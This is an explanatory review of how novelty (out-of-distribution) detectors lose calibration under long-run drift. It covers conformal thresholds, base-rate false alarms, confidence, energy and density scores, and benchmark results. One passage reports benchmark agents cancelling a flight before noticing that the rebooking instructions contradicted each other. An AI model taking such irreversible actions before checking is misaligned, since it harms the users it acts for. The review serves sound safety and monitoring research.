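# Novelty detectors under long-run distribution shift: how their calibration fails and whether the failures compound

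## What a novelty detector does and what it means for one to be calibrated

A novelty detector is a rule that scores each input to a machine-learning system and flags the input as unfamiliar when the score passes a threshold. Researchers more often call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, because it is meant to detect inputs from outside the distribution that produced the training data. It is used alongside another model, such as an image classifier, a malware filter or a robot controller. When it flags an input, the system can stop, fall back on a cautious default or ask a person. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that should detect an unknown scenario and hand control to a human.

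The longer a system stays in service, the more it depends on its novelty detector. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a data-checking toolkit, treats a changing world as "a planning assumption" for systems with long lifespans. No experiment has followed a detector for decades, so conclusions about that timescale have to combine shorter records with reasoning about mechanisms.

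### Asking a human when the situation is unfamiliar

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) is an early statement of the hope that a model trained on one distribution and used on another will often perform well, and will recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input. The paper's warning example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that transcribes noisy speech badly but reports high confidence. The paper also notes that it may be unclear what to ask in a complex task, and that there may be no time to ask in an emergency.

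Theory gives the hope some support under certain conditions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor and whose mistakes may be irreparable. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so a 99.9% chance per step leaves about 37% after 1,000 steps. They prove that in the worst case an agent either consults the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a learnable class, however, both the rate of questions and the agent's added risk can shrink towards zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the positive result to environments where actions permanently change the agent's situation. The 2024 proof assumes that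 the mentor's policy stays fixed and that advice for one input remains nearly right for similar inputs. It therefore depends on a trustworthy measure of similarity, which a novelty detector is meant to supply.

Engineers already build agents this way. *VeriOS* (2025) describes two that operate computers and phones. OS-Kairos asks a human for help when its confidence score falls below a threshold, and GEM asks when a detector flags the input as out-of-distribution. Models' ability to judge when to ask is changing quickly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred essential details in coding and database tasks. In April 2026 the models tested solved 75–89% of tasks with full information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. By early December, Meta's Muse Wonder scored about 80 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 77 on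 Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench* leaderboard.

Agents can also detect a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired each task that an agent should carry out with a near-copy that it should refuse or query. The best of 17 models from the spring of 2026 handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and some agents cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Both benchmarks are indirect evidence about novelty, because they mostly test missing or conflicting information, and a familiar task can lack a detail.

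### From an input to an alarm

Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and horse. Layer by layer, the network turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers, its internal features, which ideally place images with similar content close together. A final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

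p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax turns logits of 5 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse into probabilities of 97.5%, 1.8% and 0.7%. The largest probability is the softmax confidence. Because the three probabilities must add up to 1, none is left for "none of these", so the classifier labels a bicycle with the same logits as a cat with 97.5% confidence.

A novelty detector gives each input x a novelty score S(x), flags x when S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold, and accepts it otherwise. This notation comes from *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of some forty methods.

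Confidence detectors take the score from the classifier's own output, for instance one minus the softmax confidence. Density detectors fit a probability model to the training inputs and flag whatever the model finds improbable. Distance detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Ensemble detectors run several separately trained networks and flag inputs on which the networks disagree. (The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) has no ensemble group of its own but adds reconstruction methods, which flag an input when a network that has learned to rebuild training data rebuilds it badly.)

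All of these scores are proxies for novelty, and each family fails in its own way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this a general objection to scores based on a classifier's features or logits. An alarm also doesn't establish whether the classifier's answer is wrong, because a classifier can mislabel a familiar image or correctly label an unfamiliar one.

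### Error rates and calibration

A detector can err in two ways. Its false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs (those from the training distribution) that it flags. Its miss rate is the share of novel inputs (those from some other distribution) that it does not flag. Raising λ lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

Engineers usually have plenty of familiar data but no representative sample of future novelties, so they set the threshold using the familiar data. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, sets it at the 95th percentile of scores from a clean run, so about 5% of that run's scores lie above it. That share could differ on another clean run, and the study describes its own figure as a calibration check rather than a held-out estimate.

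Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to get a guarantee. Hold back n familiar inputs as a calibration set, score them, and compare a new input with them:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

If 9 of the 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. Suppose the detector flags every input with p ≤ 0.05. If the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only the top 50 places trigger an alarm. The false-alarm probability is therefore at most 5%, whatever score the detector uses.

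The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new input with a calibration input leaves the probabilities unchanged. Drift, which is distribution shift over time, breaks that condition. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only successful robot runs under the original conditions. For shifted conditions, the study keeps the same threshold and measures the results.

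A calibrated detector, then, is one whose actual false-alarm rate in use equals the rate for which its engineers set the threshold. (Classifiers have a different kind of calibration, in which answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.)

Most papers instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score familiar inputs as more novel than novel ones. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay perfect even when calibration becomes very poor.

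Suppose familiar inputs score between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and novel inputs between 2 and 3. A threshold of 0.95 gives a 5% false-alarm rate and no misses. If a new camera then adds 1 to every score, the AUROC is still 1, but the detector flags every familiar input. If the camera had subtracted 2.5 instead, the AUROC would again be 1 and the detector would miss every novel input.

Another commonly reported figure, FPR95 (the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate), does not close this gap. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for agents that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous test scores and then counts false alarms. An operator in the field has no labelled novelties to set the threshold with.

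FPR95 also has two opposite meanings. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that papers cite one another's figures but switch conventions without saying so. Zhang and colleagues count novel inputs as the positives, so a false positive is a false alarm. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) count familiar inputs as the positives, so a false positive is a miss. An FPR95 of 20% therefore means either 20% false alarms with 5% misses, or 5% false alarms with 20% misses.

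### Why most alarms can be false

Even a calibrated detector can bury its operator in false alarms when novelty is rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are novel. The share of alarms that are real, known as precision, is

π × (1 − miss rate) / [π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the detector catches 90% of novel inputs. Among a million inputs, 1,000 are novel, and 900 of them trigger an alarm. Of the 999,000 familiar inputs, 49,950 also trigger one. Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms, or 1.8%, are therefore correct.

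Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000, and Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that it still applied. The same arithmetic can reverse a comparison between detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of a single detector's alarms are correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high.

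The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms in the million-input example to be real. Certifying a rate that low with conformal p-values takes more than 1,100 calibration inputs, because a p-value based on n calibration inputs can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists the human effects of false alarms as wasted effort, lost trust and alarm fatigue, in which people start to ignore real warnings too.

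Drift can make a detector look better without improving it. If the novel share of inputs rises from 0.1% to 10% and the detector's two error rates stay the same, two thirds of its alarms will be real, but only because novel inputs are more common. It will also flag 13.5% of all inputs, which may be more than the people on call can handle.

### What changes, and how fast

In covariate shift, the inputs look different but still belong to known classes, as when a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime images is used in fog. In semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes or situations absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes that need separate detectors. One would report that a bicycle is an unknown object, and the other would report that darkness has made familiar objects harder to recognise.

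The two cases call for different responses. A foggy image of a truck still has a correct label among the known ones, so the system can often carry on with less confidence in its answers, or engineers can add foggy images to the training data. No known label is correct for the bicycle, so the system has to abstain until somebody adds a class. The distinction also makes the word "familiar" ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog, which makes flagging it a false alarm, whereas a strict comparison with the training data would count it as novel. A false-alarm rate measured under drift therefore means little unless we know which definition was used.

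A detector that examines only inputs cannot detect some kinds of change. DataEval describes concept drift in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct labels change, for example when a new vehicle variant resembles an old class but belongs in another. Tests that compare whole batches of data with the training set can miss a few real anomalies because averaging over the batch hides them.

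The speed of drift also matters. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumer behaviour as an example of sudden drift. In gradual drift, old and new patterns mix while the new ones become more common. In incremental drift, the pattern passes through intermediate forms with no clear boundary. In recurrent drift, an old pattern comes back.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) analyses how the speed of a shift affects a running average that gives old data less and less weight. If each step keeps 99% of the old average, the data from before a sudden jump lose half their influence after 69 steps, and the average keeps recovering. Under steady drift, the average stays behind the current value by a constant amount, which in this example is about 99 steps' worth of movement. It therefore makes sense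 to pause after a jump, collect new labelled data and refit once, but to refit on a schedule under steady drift. Steady drift is also harder to spot, because it may not cause a burst of alarms in any single week.

### Error that grows and error that compounds

A detector can get worse with time in two ways. Its error may grow because the world has moved further from the training data, or it may compound, meaning that the errors of one period raise the error rate of the next. If the world stopped changing, the first kind of error would stay where it was, but compounding error could keep rising.

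*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, finds no general rule that risk increases with distributional distance, since much depends on which features change. Large changes in irrelevant features can be harmless, and drift that raises scores can offset drift that lowers them.

A detector's errors can compound only if earlier errors contribute to later ones. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes intrinsic drift, which would happen anyway, from performative drift, which a model's own predictions cause. For instance, a traffic forecast that diverts drivers changes the traffic the model will have to forecast tomorrow. Errors feed back more directly when a model retrains on its own labels. They can also feed back through people, as in alarm fatigue, where repeated false alarms lead people to ignore later ones.

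A feedback route alone does not make error run away. Suppose each period adds fresh error a and carries over a fraction r of the previous period's error:

e(next) = a + r × e(now)

If r is below 1, the error settles at a / (1 − r), which is 4% when a is 2% and r is 0.5. If r exceeds 1, the error grows until it reaches its maximum. Over a given period, compounding error can still be smaller than error that grows by a fixed amount. An error rate that starts at 2% and gains two percentage points a year reaches 22% after ten years. One that starts at 2% and grows by a tenth of its current value each year reaches 5.2% in that time and doesn't overtake the first until year 39.

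## Confidence scores on ImageNet: confident errors and false alarms

Confidence detectors take less computation to run than other novelty detectors because the classifier has already computed the logits they need. Researchers test them mostly on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In these tests, the detectors repeatedly miss novel images that the classifier labels with high confidence, and they raise false alarms on familiar objects in an unfamiliar style or condition.

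### Three scores from the same logits

Let z_k be the logit for class k and p_k its softmax probability. With the signs arranged so that a higher score means a more novel input, the three standard scores are:

softmax score = 1 − max_k p_k

max-logit score = −max_k z_k

energy score = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The softmax score has been the usual baseline since 2016. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed the maximum logit as a better baseline for classifiers with many classes, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score. The cat, dog and horse classifier shows how the three differ:

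| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 98% | 5 | −5.02 |
| 2, −2, −3 | 98% | 2 | −2.02 |
| 8, 8, 0 | 50% | 8 | −8.69 |

The softmax score depends only on the differences between logits, so it is the same for the first two images even though every logit is three lower for the second. Those lower logits may mean that the image has few features the network can use. The third row could be a photograph of a cat beside a dog. Its softmax confidence is low even though nothing in it is new, while its largest logit and its energy both indicate a very familiar image. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* describes this problem in large label sets, where many classes resemble one another and a familiar image can get low confidence because its exact class is hard to determine.

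Energy is close to the negative of the largest logit. The two differ by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues also derive an identity that links energy to softmax confidence:

log(softmax confidence) = energy + largest logit

Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs and raise their largest logit. These two effects partly cancel in the softmax score, which therefore loses information. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier to tell apart.

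With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score missed an average of 51% of novel images across six sets, while the energy score missed 33%. Energy improved the ranking over all thresholds only slightly, raising the average AUROC from 0.909 to 0.919. On images of textures, it lowered the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.852.

### Why confidence can rise with distance

Consider a classifier with a single input x and two classes, whose logits are 2x and 0. Suppose its training inputs all lay between −1 and 1. For positive x, its confidence is

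1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

which is 0.88 at x = 1, 0.9975 at x = 3 and 0.99995 at x = 5. The classifier has learned only on which side of zero an input lies, and an input at 5 is further from that boundary than anything in the training data. A confidence detector would flag inputs near zero, in the middle of the training data, and accept the input at 5. Energy does no better here, since it falls from −2.1 at x = 1 to −10.0 at x = 5.

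*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the same thing happens in a large class of real networks. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. A network built from ReLUs, including the common convolutional and residual designs, divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

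As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters one of the regions and never leaves it, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the softmax probability of its class tends to 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same weights within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues think any normally trained network will meet. It covers almost every direction x, except those in which two classes tie for the highest rate. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

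Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values, all four networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

They conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. That claim is too broad to cover the max-logit and energy scores. If the winning logit is −α and the runner-up is −3α, softmax confidence tends to 1 as α grows, but energy rises, so an energy detector would eventually flag the input. Both scores fail along with softmax when the winning logit grows, as in the one-input example.

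In some classifiers, confidence does not rise with distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from these points, the bumps approach zero, so the logits become nearly equal and the confidence for K classes approaches 1/K. Hein and colleagues leave open how to get the same guarantee for an ordinary neural network.

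### Some forty methods and no single winner

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues mainly used ResNet-50 as the classifier for ImageNet-1K. This convolutional network labels 76% of the familiar test images correctly. For ImageNet, they split the novel images into near and far groups by measured difficulty. The near group includes 49,000 images from 980 other categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. The far group includes close-up textures and wildlife photographs. Because of how the images were split, the near group is harder by construction, and only the size of the gap between the groups is informative.

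The table gives the AUROC of the three standard scores and of ASH, a method that deletes a large share of the network's activations before the network computes the logits.

| Score | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Max-logit | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

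ASH was the strongest method on an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier, but on CIFAR-10 it did much worse than plain softmax. It also lost much of its advantage when the ImageNet classifier was a vision transformer instead of a ResNet. No method was best on every dataset. The transformers were more accurate classifiers (about 81%), but they were not clearly better at detecting novelty.

For near novelty on ImageNet, the choice among the three standard scores hardly matters, because each ranks about a quarter of the pairs of familiar and novel images in the wrong order. The best near result, 0.82, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a way of training on altered copies of the images. Because the best detector depends on the network, engineers who replace the classifier in a long-lived system can't assume that the old detector is still the right choice.

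### Familiar objects in unfamiliar styles

Most benchmarks take their familiar test images from the same source as the training data. Zhang and colleagues also ran what they call full-spectrum tests, in which harmlessly changed images also count as familiar. They added corrupted images (with blur or noise, for example), known objects in other artistic styles, and newly collected photographs. The novel images stayed the same.

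On ImageNet-1K, AUROC for near novelty fell by more than 0.10 for most methods. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.61 for near novelty and from 0.85 to 0.72 for far novelty. MOS, which uses a two-level hierarchy of classes, had the smallest drop for near novelty, from 0.73 to 0.66. The novel images had not changed, so the whole loss comes from changed familiar images that score as more novel than clean ones. A threshold set on clean photographs would therefore very probably produce more false alarms than intended, although AUROC does not measure how many more.

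The classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on the clean familiar images to 54% on the enlarged set, so some of those alarms would usefully flag images that it had mislabelled.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) set out to separate the two kinds of shift. They chose classes absent from ImageNet-1K but present in ImageNet-21K, since photographs from the same collection should differ little in style. They removed every class above or below a known one in the label hierarchy, so that "frozen dessert" could not count as novel when "ice cream" was known. They also removed all organisms, whose categories overlap confusingly, and pairs that people can't tell apart in a photograph, such as violin and viola. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

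Most of the progress since the softmax baseline disappears on this cleaner test. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, a version of ASH beat softmax by 0.055 AUROC on OpenImage-O, an older set of novel images from another source. On the new set it scored 0.795, slightly below softmax's 0.798, and the best of nine detectors reached only 0.807. Some of the earlier gains apparently came from differences in how people collected the photographs.

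Yang and colleagues then compared changed images of familiar classes with photographs of new classes. A detector of semantic shift should give the new classes higher novelty scores.

| Changed familiar images | Softmax | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Other artistic styles | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Sketches | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For sketches and other styles, all nine detectors fell below 0.5. They tended to rate a sketch of a known object as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one, and this tendency was stronger with the newer scores than with softmax.

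Distance from the training data does not fully explain why detectors pick out sketches more easily than new classes. Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure how far each image lay from its nearest ImageNet-1K image. At similar distances, Energy and two other recent detectors still picked out restyled images more easily than new classes. Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar data, so every comparison should come out near 0.5. The detectors nonetheless rated blurred images as novel and noisy ones as familiar, so part of their response comes from crude image statistics unrelated to training.

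The ranking of methods changes again when the detector must flag misclassified familiar images as well as all images of new classes. With clean ImageNet-1K images on the familiar side, softmax reached 0.869, max-logit 0.841 and energy 0.831. Yang and colleagues traced the difference between softmax and max-logit to misclassified familiar images, which max-logit more often rated as familiar. Max-logit is therefore worse at finding errors, though slightly better at finding new classes, and a system facing drift has to deal with both.

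### Novelty by degrees

A new class can differ slightly or greatly from the training data, and most benchmarks ignore how much it differs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. They sorted more than 11 million ImageNet-21K images into 64 subsets by combining eight levels of semantic shift with eight levels of covariate shift.

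To measure the shifts, they used CLIP, a model that places images and their written descriptions in one space of features. They wrote pairs of descriptions that differed only in the object or only in the style, and learned a rotation of the feature space that put objects in one half of the coordinates and styles in the other. An image's semantic shift is then its distance, in the object half, from nearby ImageNet-1K images. (In practice they used the tenth-nearest, because the nearest was too noisy.)

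For most of the eight detectors tested, AUROC rose by nearly 0.40 from the smallest to the largest semantic shift. For softmax, the gain was about 0.056 per level. Covariate shift had a smaller, opposite effect. Each level lowered softmax's AUROC by about 0.02, presumably because an unusual style makes it harder for the network to extract the content that would reveal a new class.

Some of the poor performance at small shifts is due to overlapping labels. For example, "African bush elephant" counts as a new class even though ImageNet-1K already contains "African elephant", so a detector that accepts the image is arguably right. Softmax had an AUROC of 0.68 on all of ImageNet-21K and 0.795 on the subsets with larger semantic shifts, where such overlaps are rarer.

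Long and colleagues found that semantic shift mattered most, whereas Yang and colleagues found detectors more sensitive to covariate shift. Two differences between the tests probably explain the disagreement. Styles vary little within ImageNet-21K, and Long and colleagues used only ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs as familiar images, so their test could not measure false alarms on familiar objects shown in other styles. When they generated artificial images in 51 styles, including paper cut-outs, several detectors flagged images more readily as the style became more extreme, though the effect was close to zero for softmax.

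The result need not contradict the theorem on ReLU networks, in which confidence rises with distance, because the theorem concerns a single input scaled up without limit, while Long and colleagues measured distance in meaning among ordinary photographs. A camera whose signal slowly becomes stronger could produce the first kind of distance, and new kinds of object produce the second. How well a confidence detector performs under long drift would therefore depend on the direction of the drift as well as its size.

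The graded results suggest that if new classes appeared gradually, starting close to the known ones, a confidence detector would miss many of the early cases and catch more of the later ones. This is an extrapolation, because the eight levels are separate sets of images rather than successive stages of one shift over time.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures have a common cause. A classifier learns whatever separates its known classes from one another, and it has no reason to learn what separates them from everything else. Low confidence means that the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. A novelty detector needs to establish something else, namely whether the input came from another distribution. (They make related objections to density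 models, feature distances and Bayesian uncertainty.)

If they are right, confidence should fail in two directions, and Li and colleagues report both. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. The classifiers were much less confident on these images than on other familiar ones. When Li and colleagues compared only these multi-label images with the new classes of *ImageNet-OOD*, the AUROC was around 0.6. Yang and colleagues had measured about 0.8 for the whole ImageNet-1K test set, though with a different selection of networks.

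Classifiers can also fail the opposite way, by giving a novel image high confidence. In a small demonstration, a network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it gave to real trucks. Li and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 classifiers, from small ResNets to large transformers pretrained on internet-scale data, using three sets of novel images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score accepted an average of 66.5% of the novel ones. The averages for max-logit and energy were also above 60%.

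Their evidence from language is less clear. BART, a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, accepted about 95% of the examples in another dataset, SNLI, at the same kind of threshold. A detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would do equally well. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, and differs mainly in using image captions. If only semantic shift counts as novelty, accepting those examples was correct.

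The main reply to the thesis is that a detector can be useful without measuring novelty directly. ASH's AUROC of 0.96 on far novelty is good for a method that uses only a classifier, and on the graded benchmark, detection improves as the meaning of an image moves away from the known classes. Li and colleagues accept that such methods can achieve reasonable benchmark results, but argue that training a classifier does not guarantee a link between low confidence and novelty, so the link can fail on a kind of input that nobody tested. They found one such case among the texture images, where confidence on striped patterns was indistinguishable from confidence on familiar photographs.

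This matters more for a detector in long service than for one on a benchmark. Benchmark scores are averages over novelties that researchers already have, but a detector in service will meet whatever novelties drift brings. If those were mainly the equivalent of striped patterns, the average would be a poor estimate of the detector's miss rate.

### What further training can change

One remedy is to train the classifier to be unsure about examples of novel inputs. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images, including noise adjusted to make the classifier as confident as possible. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.85 to 0.98, but the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images, which show other everyday objects in the same format, stayed at about 0.85. Scaling up noise could still make the classifier 99.9% confident after the training, but the factor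 required rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

Real photographs work better as examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network to give low energy to familiar images and high energy to images from a large, varied web collection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the average miss rate fell from 33% to 3.3%. But Zhang and colleagues found that such training helped mainly when the novel test images resembled the novel examples used in training. For far novelty, several methods that used no such examples did better.

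Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a broad set of outside images. Li and colleagues report that it improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most new classes, but reduced its accuracy on altered or newly collected images of the known classes by more than ten percentage points. Outlier exposure could therefore be a poor choice under drift, because the classifier would be worse at handling the harmless changes that make up part of any drift.

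They also tried adding an explicit "something else" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. Such a class covers the novelties its designers foresaw, or similar ones.

Larger and more varied pretraining is the more promising remedy. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple ImageNet-1K classifier on top of DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels on a very large image collection. The resulting model outperformed a network of similar design trained only on ImageNet-1K in every comparison, for both near and far novelty, with and without changed familiar images. CLIP improved the detection of far novelty but showed no clear gain for near novelty.

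Li and colleagues examined 54 pretrained models and agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Up to about 75% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, novelty detection improved almost linearly with classifier accuracy. Above that level, the pretraining data made a large difference. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K were suddenly much better at detecting the new classes in *ImageNet-OOD*, with almost no change in accuracy.

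The likely reason is that *ImageNet-OOD* takes its images from ImageNet-21K. The "novel" classes were new to the final classifier, but pretraining had already included images like them. Benchmarks can therefore overstate how much pretraining would help with things that appear only after deployment. A very broad pretraining set may still contain something similar to a future novelty, but that becomes less likely the longer the model runs without an update.

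## Density models that find unfamiliar images more probable

A density model seems to avoid the classifier's weakness, because it learns what the training inputs look like and not only what separates their labels. It gives every possible input x a probability density p(x), or likelihood. Training raises the density of the training inputs, and since the total probability must be 1, density has to fall elsewhere. Low density therefore looks like the natural sign of novelty, and Christopher Bishop proposed using it that way in 1994. The novelty score is

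S(x) = −log p(x)

However, the density in a small region must be multiplied by the region's volume to give the probability of landing there, and volume matters enormously in an image with thousands of pixel values.

### House numbers that score as familiar

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on three kinds of model. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code, rebuilds it and gives an approximate density. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible function f that turns images into Gaussian noise, so its density is exact:

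log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x.

The results for Glow are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a more probable image.

| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Images from another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
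| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. Glow therefore gave a typical image of a house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for the same two datasets, which means that when the detector compared a photograph with a house number, it scored the photograph as less familiar about 92% of the time.

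PixelCNN and the VAE showed the same reversal, as did Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. More training did not help, since the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout, and averaging five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. But the effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

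### Simple images are easy to predict

The most probable images were single-colour ones, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. Serrà and colleagues estimated the complexity of images by compressing them with ordinary software such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9. The compressor alone would have detected novelty about as well as the trained model. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) also connects likelihood with compression, noting that a model may compress another dataset better than the one it was trained on.

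Nalisnick and colleagues derived part of the effect for a version of Glow whose stretching term is constant. Images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less (variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1). In an approximation around the shared average, the model assigns a higher likelihood to the set with the smaller variance, whatever its parameter values.

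Flows make this problem worse by learning patterns that most images share. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the layers of RealNVP, an older flow. Each layer uses some of the pixels to predict the rest, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in almost any picture, so a flow trained only on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits very well.

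Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the flows had enough capacity to separate two datasets by training one to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. When they trained flows on the internal features of an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels, familiar data scored as more probable than unfamiliar data in every pairing, although the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was still only 0.73.

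### High density where there are no samples

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, even though it assigns a higher probability density to house numbers than to its own training data. A Gaussian shows how both can be true. In a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, where each pixel value varies independently with variance 1, the density is highest at the centre. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1, so its distance is close to √3,072, or 55.4. About 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from it.

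The density at the centre is e^1,536 (about 10^667) times the density at distance 55.4. Yet fewer than one sample in ten trillion falls within a distance of 50, because the space near the centre has so little volume. The samples form a thin shell, known as the typical set, and the plain grey image is far from it.

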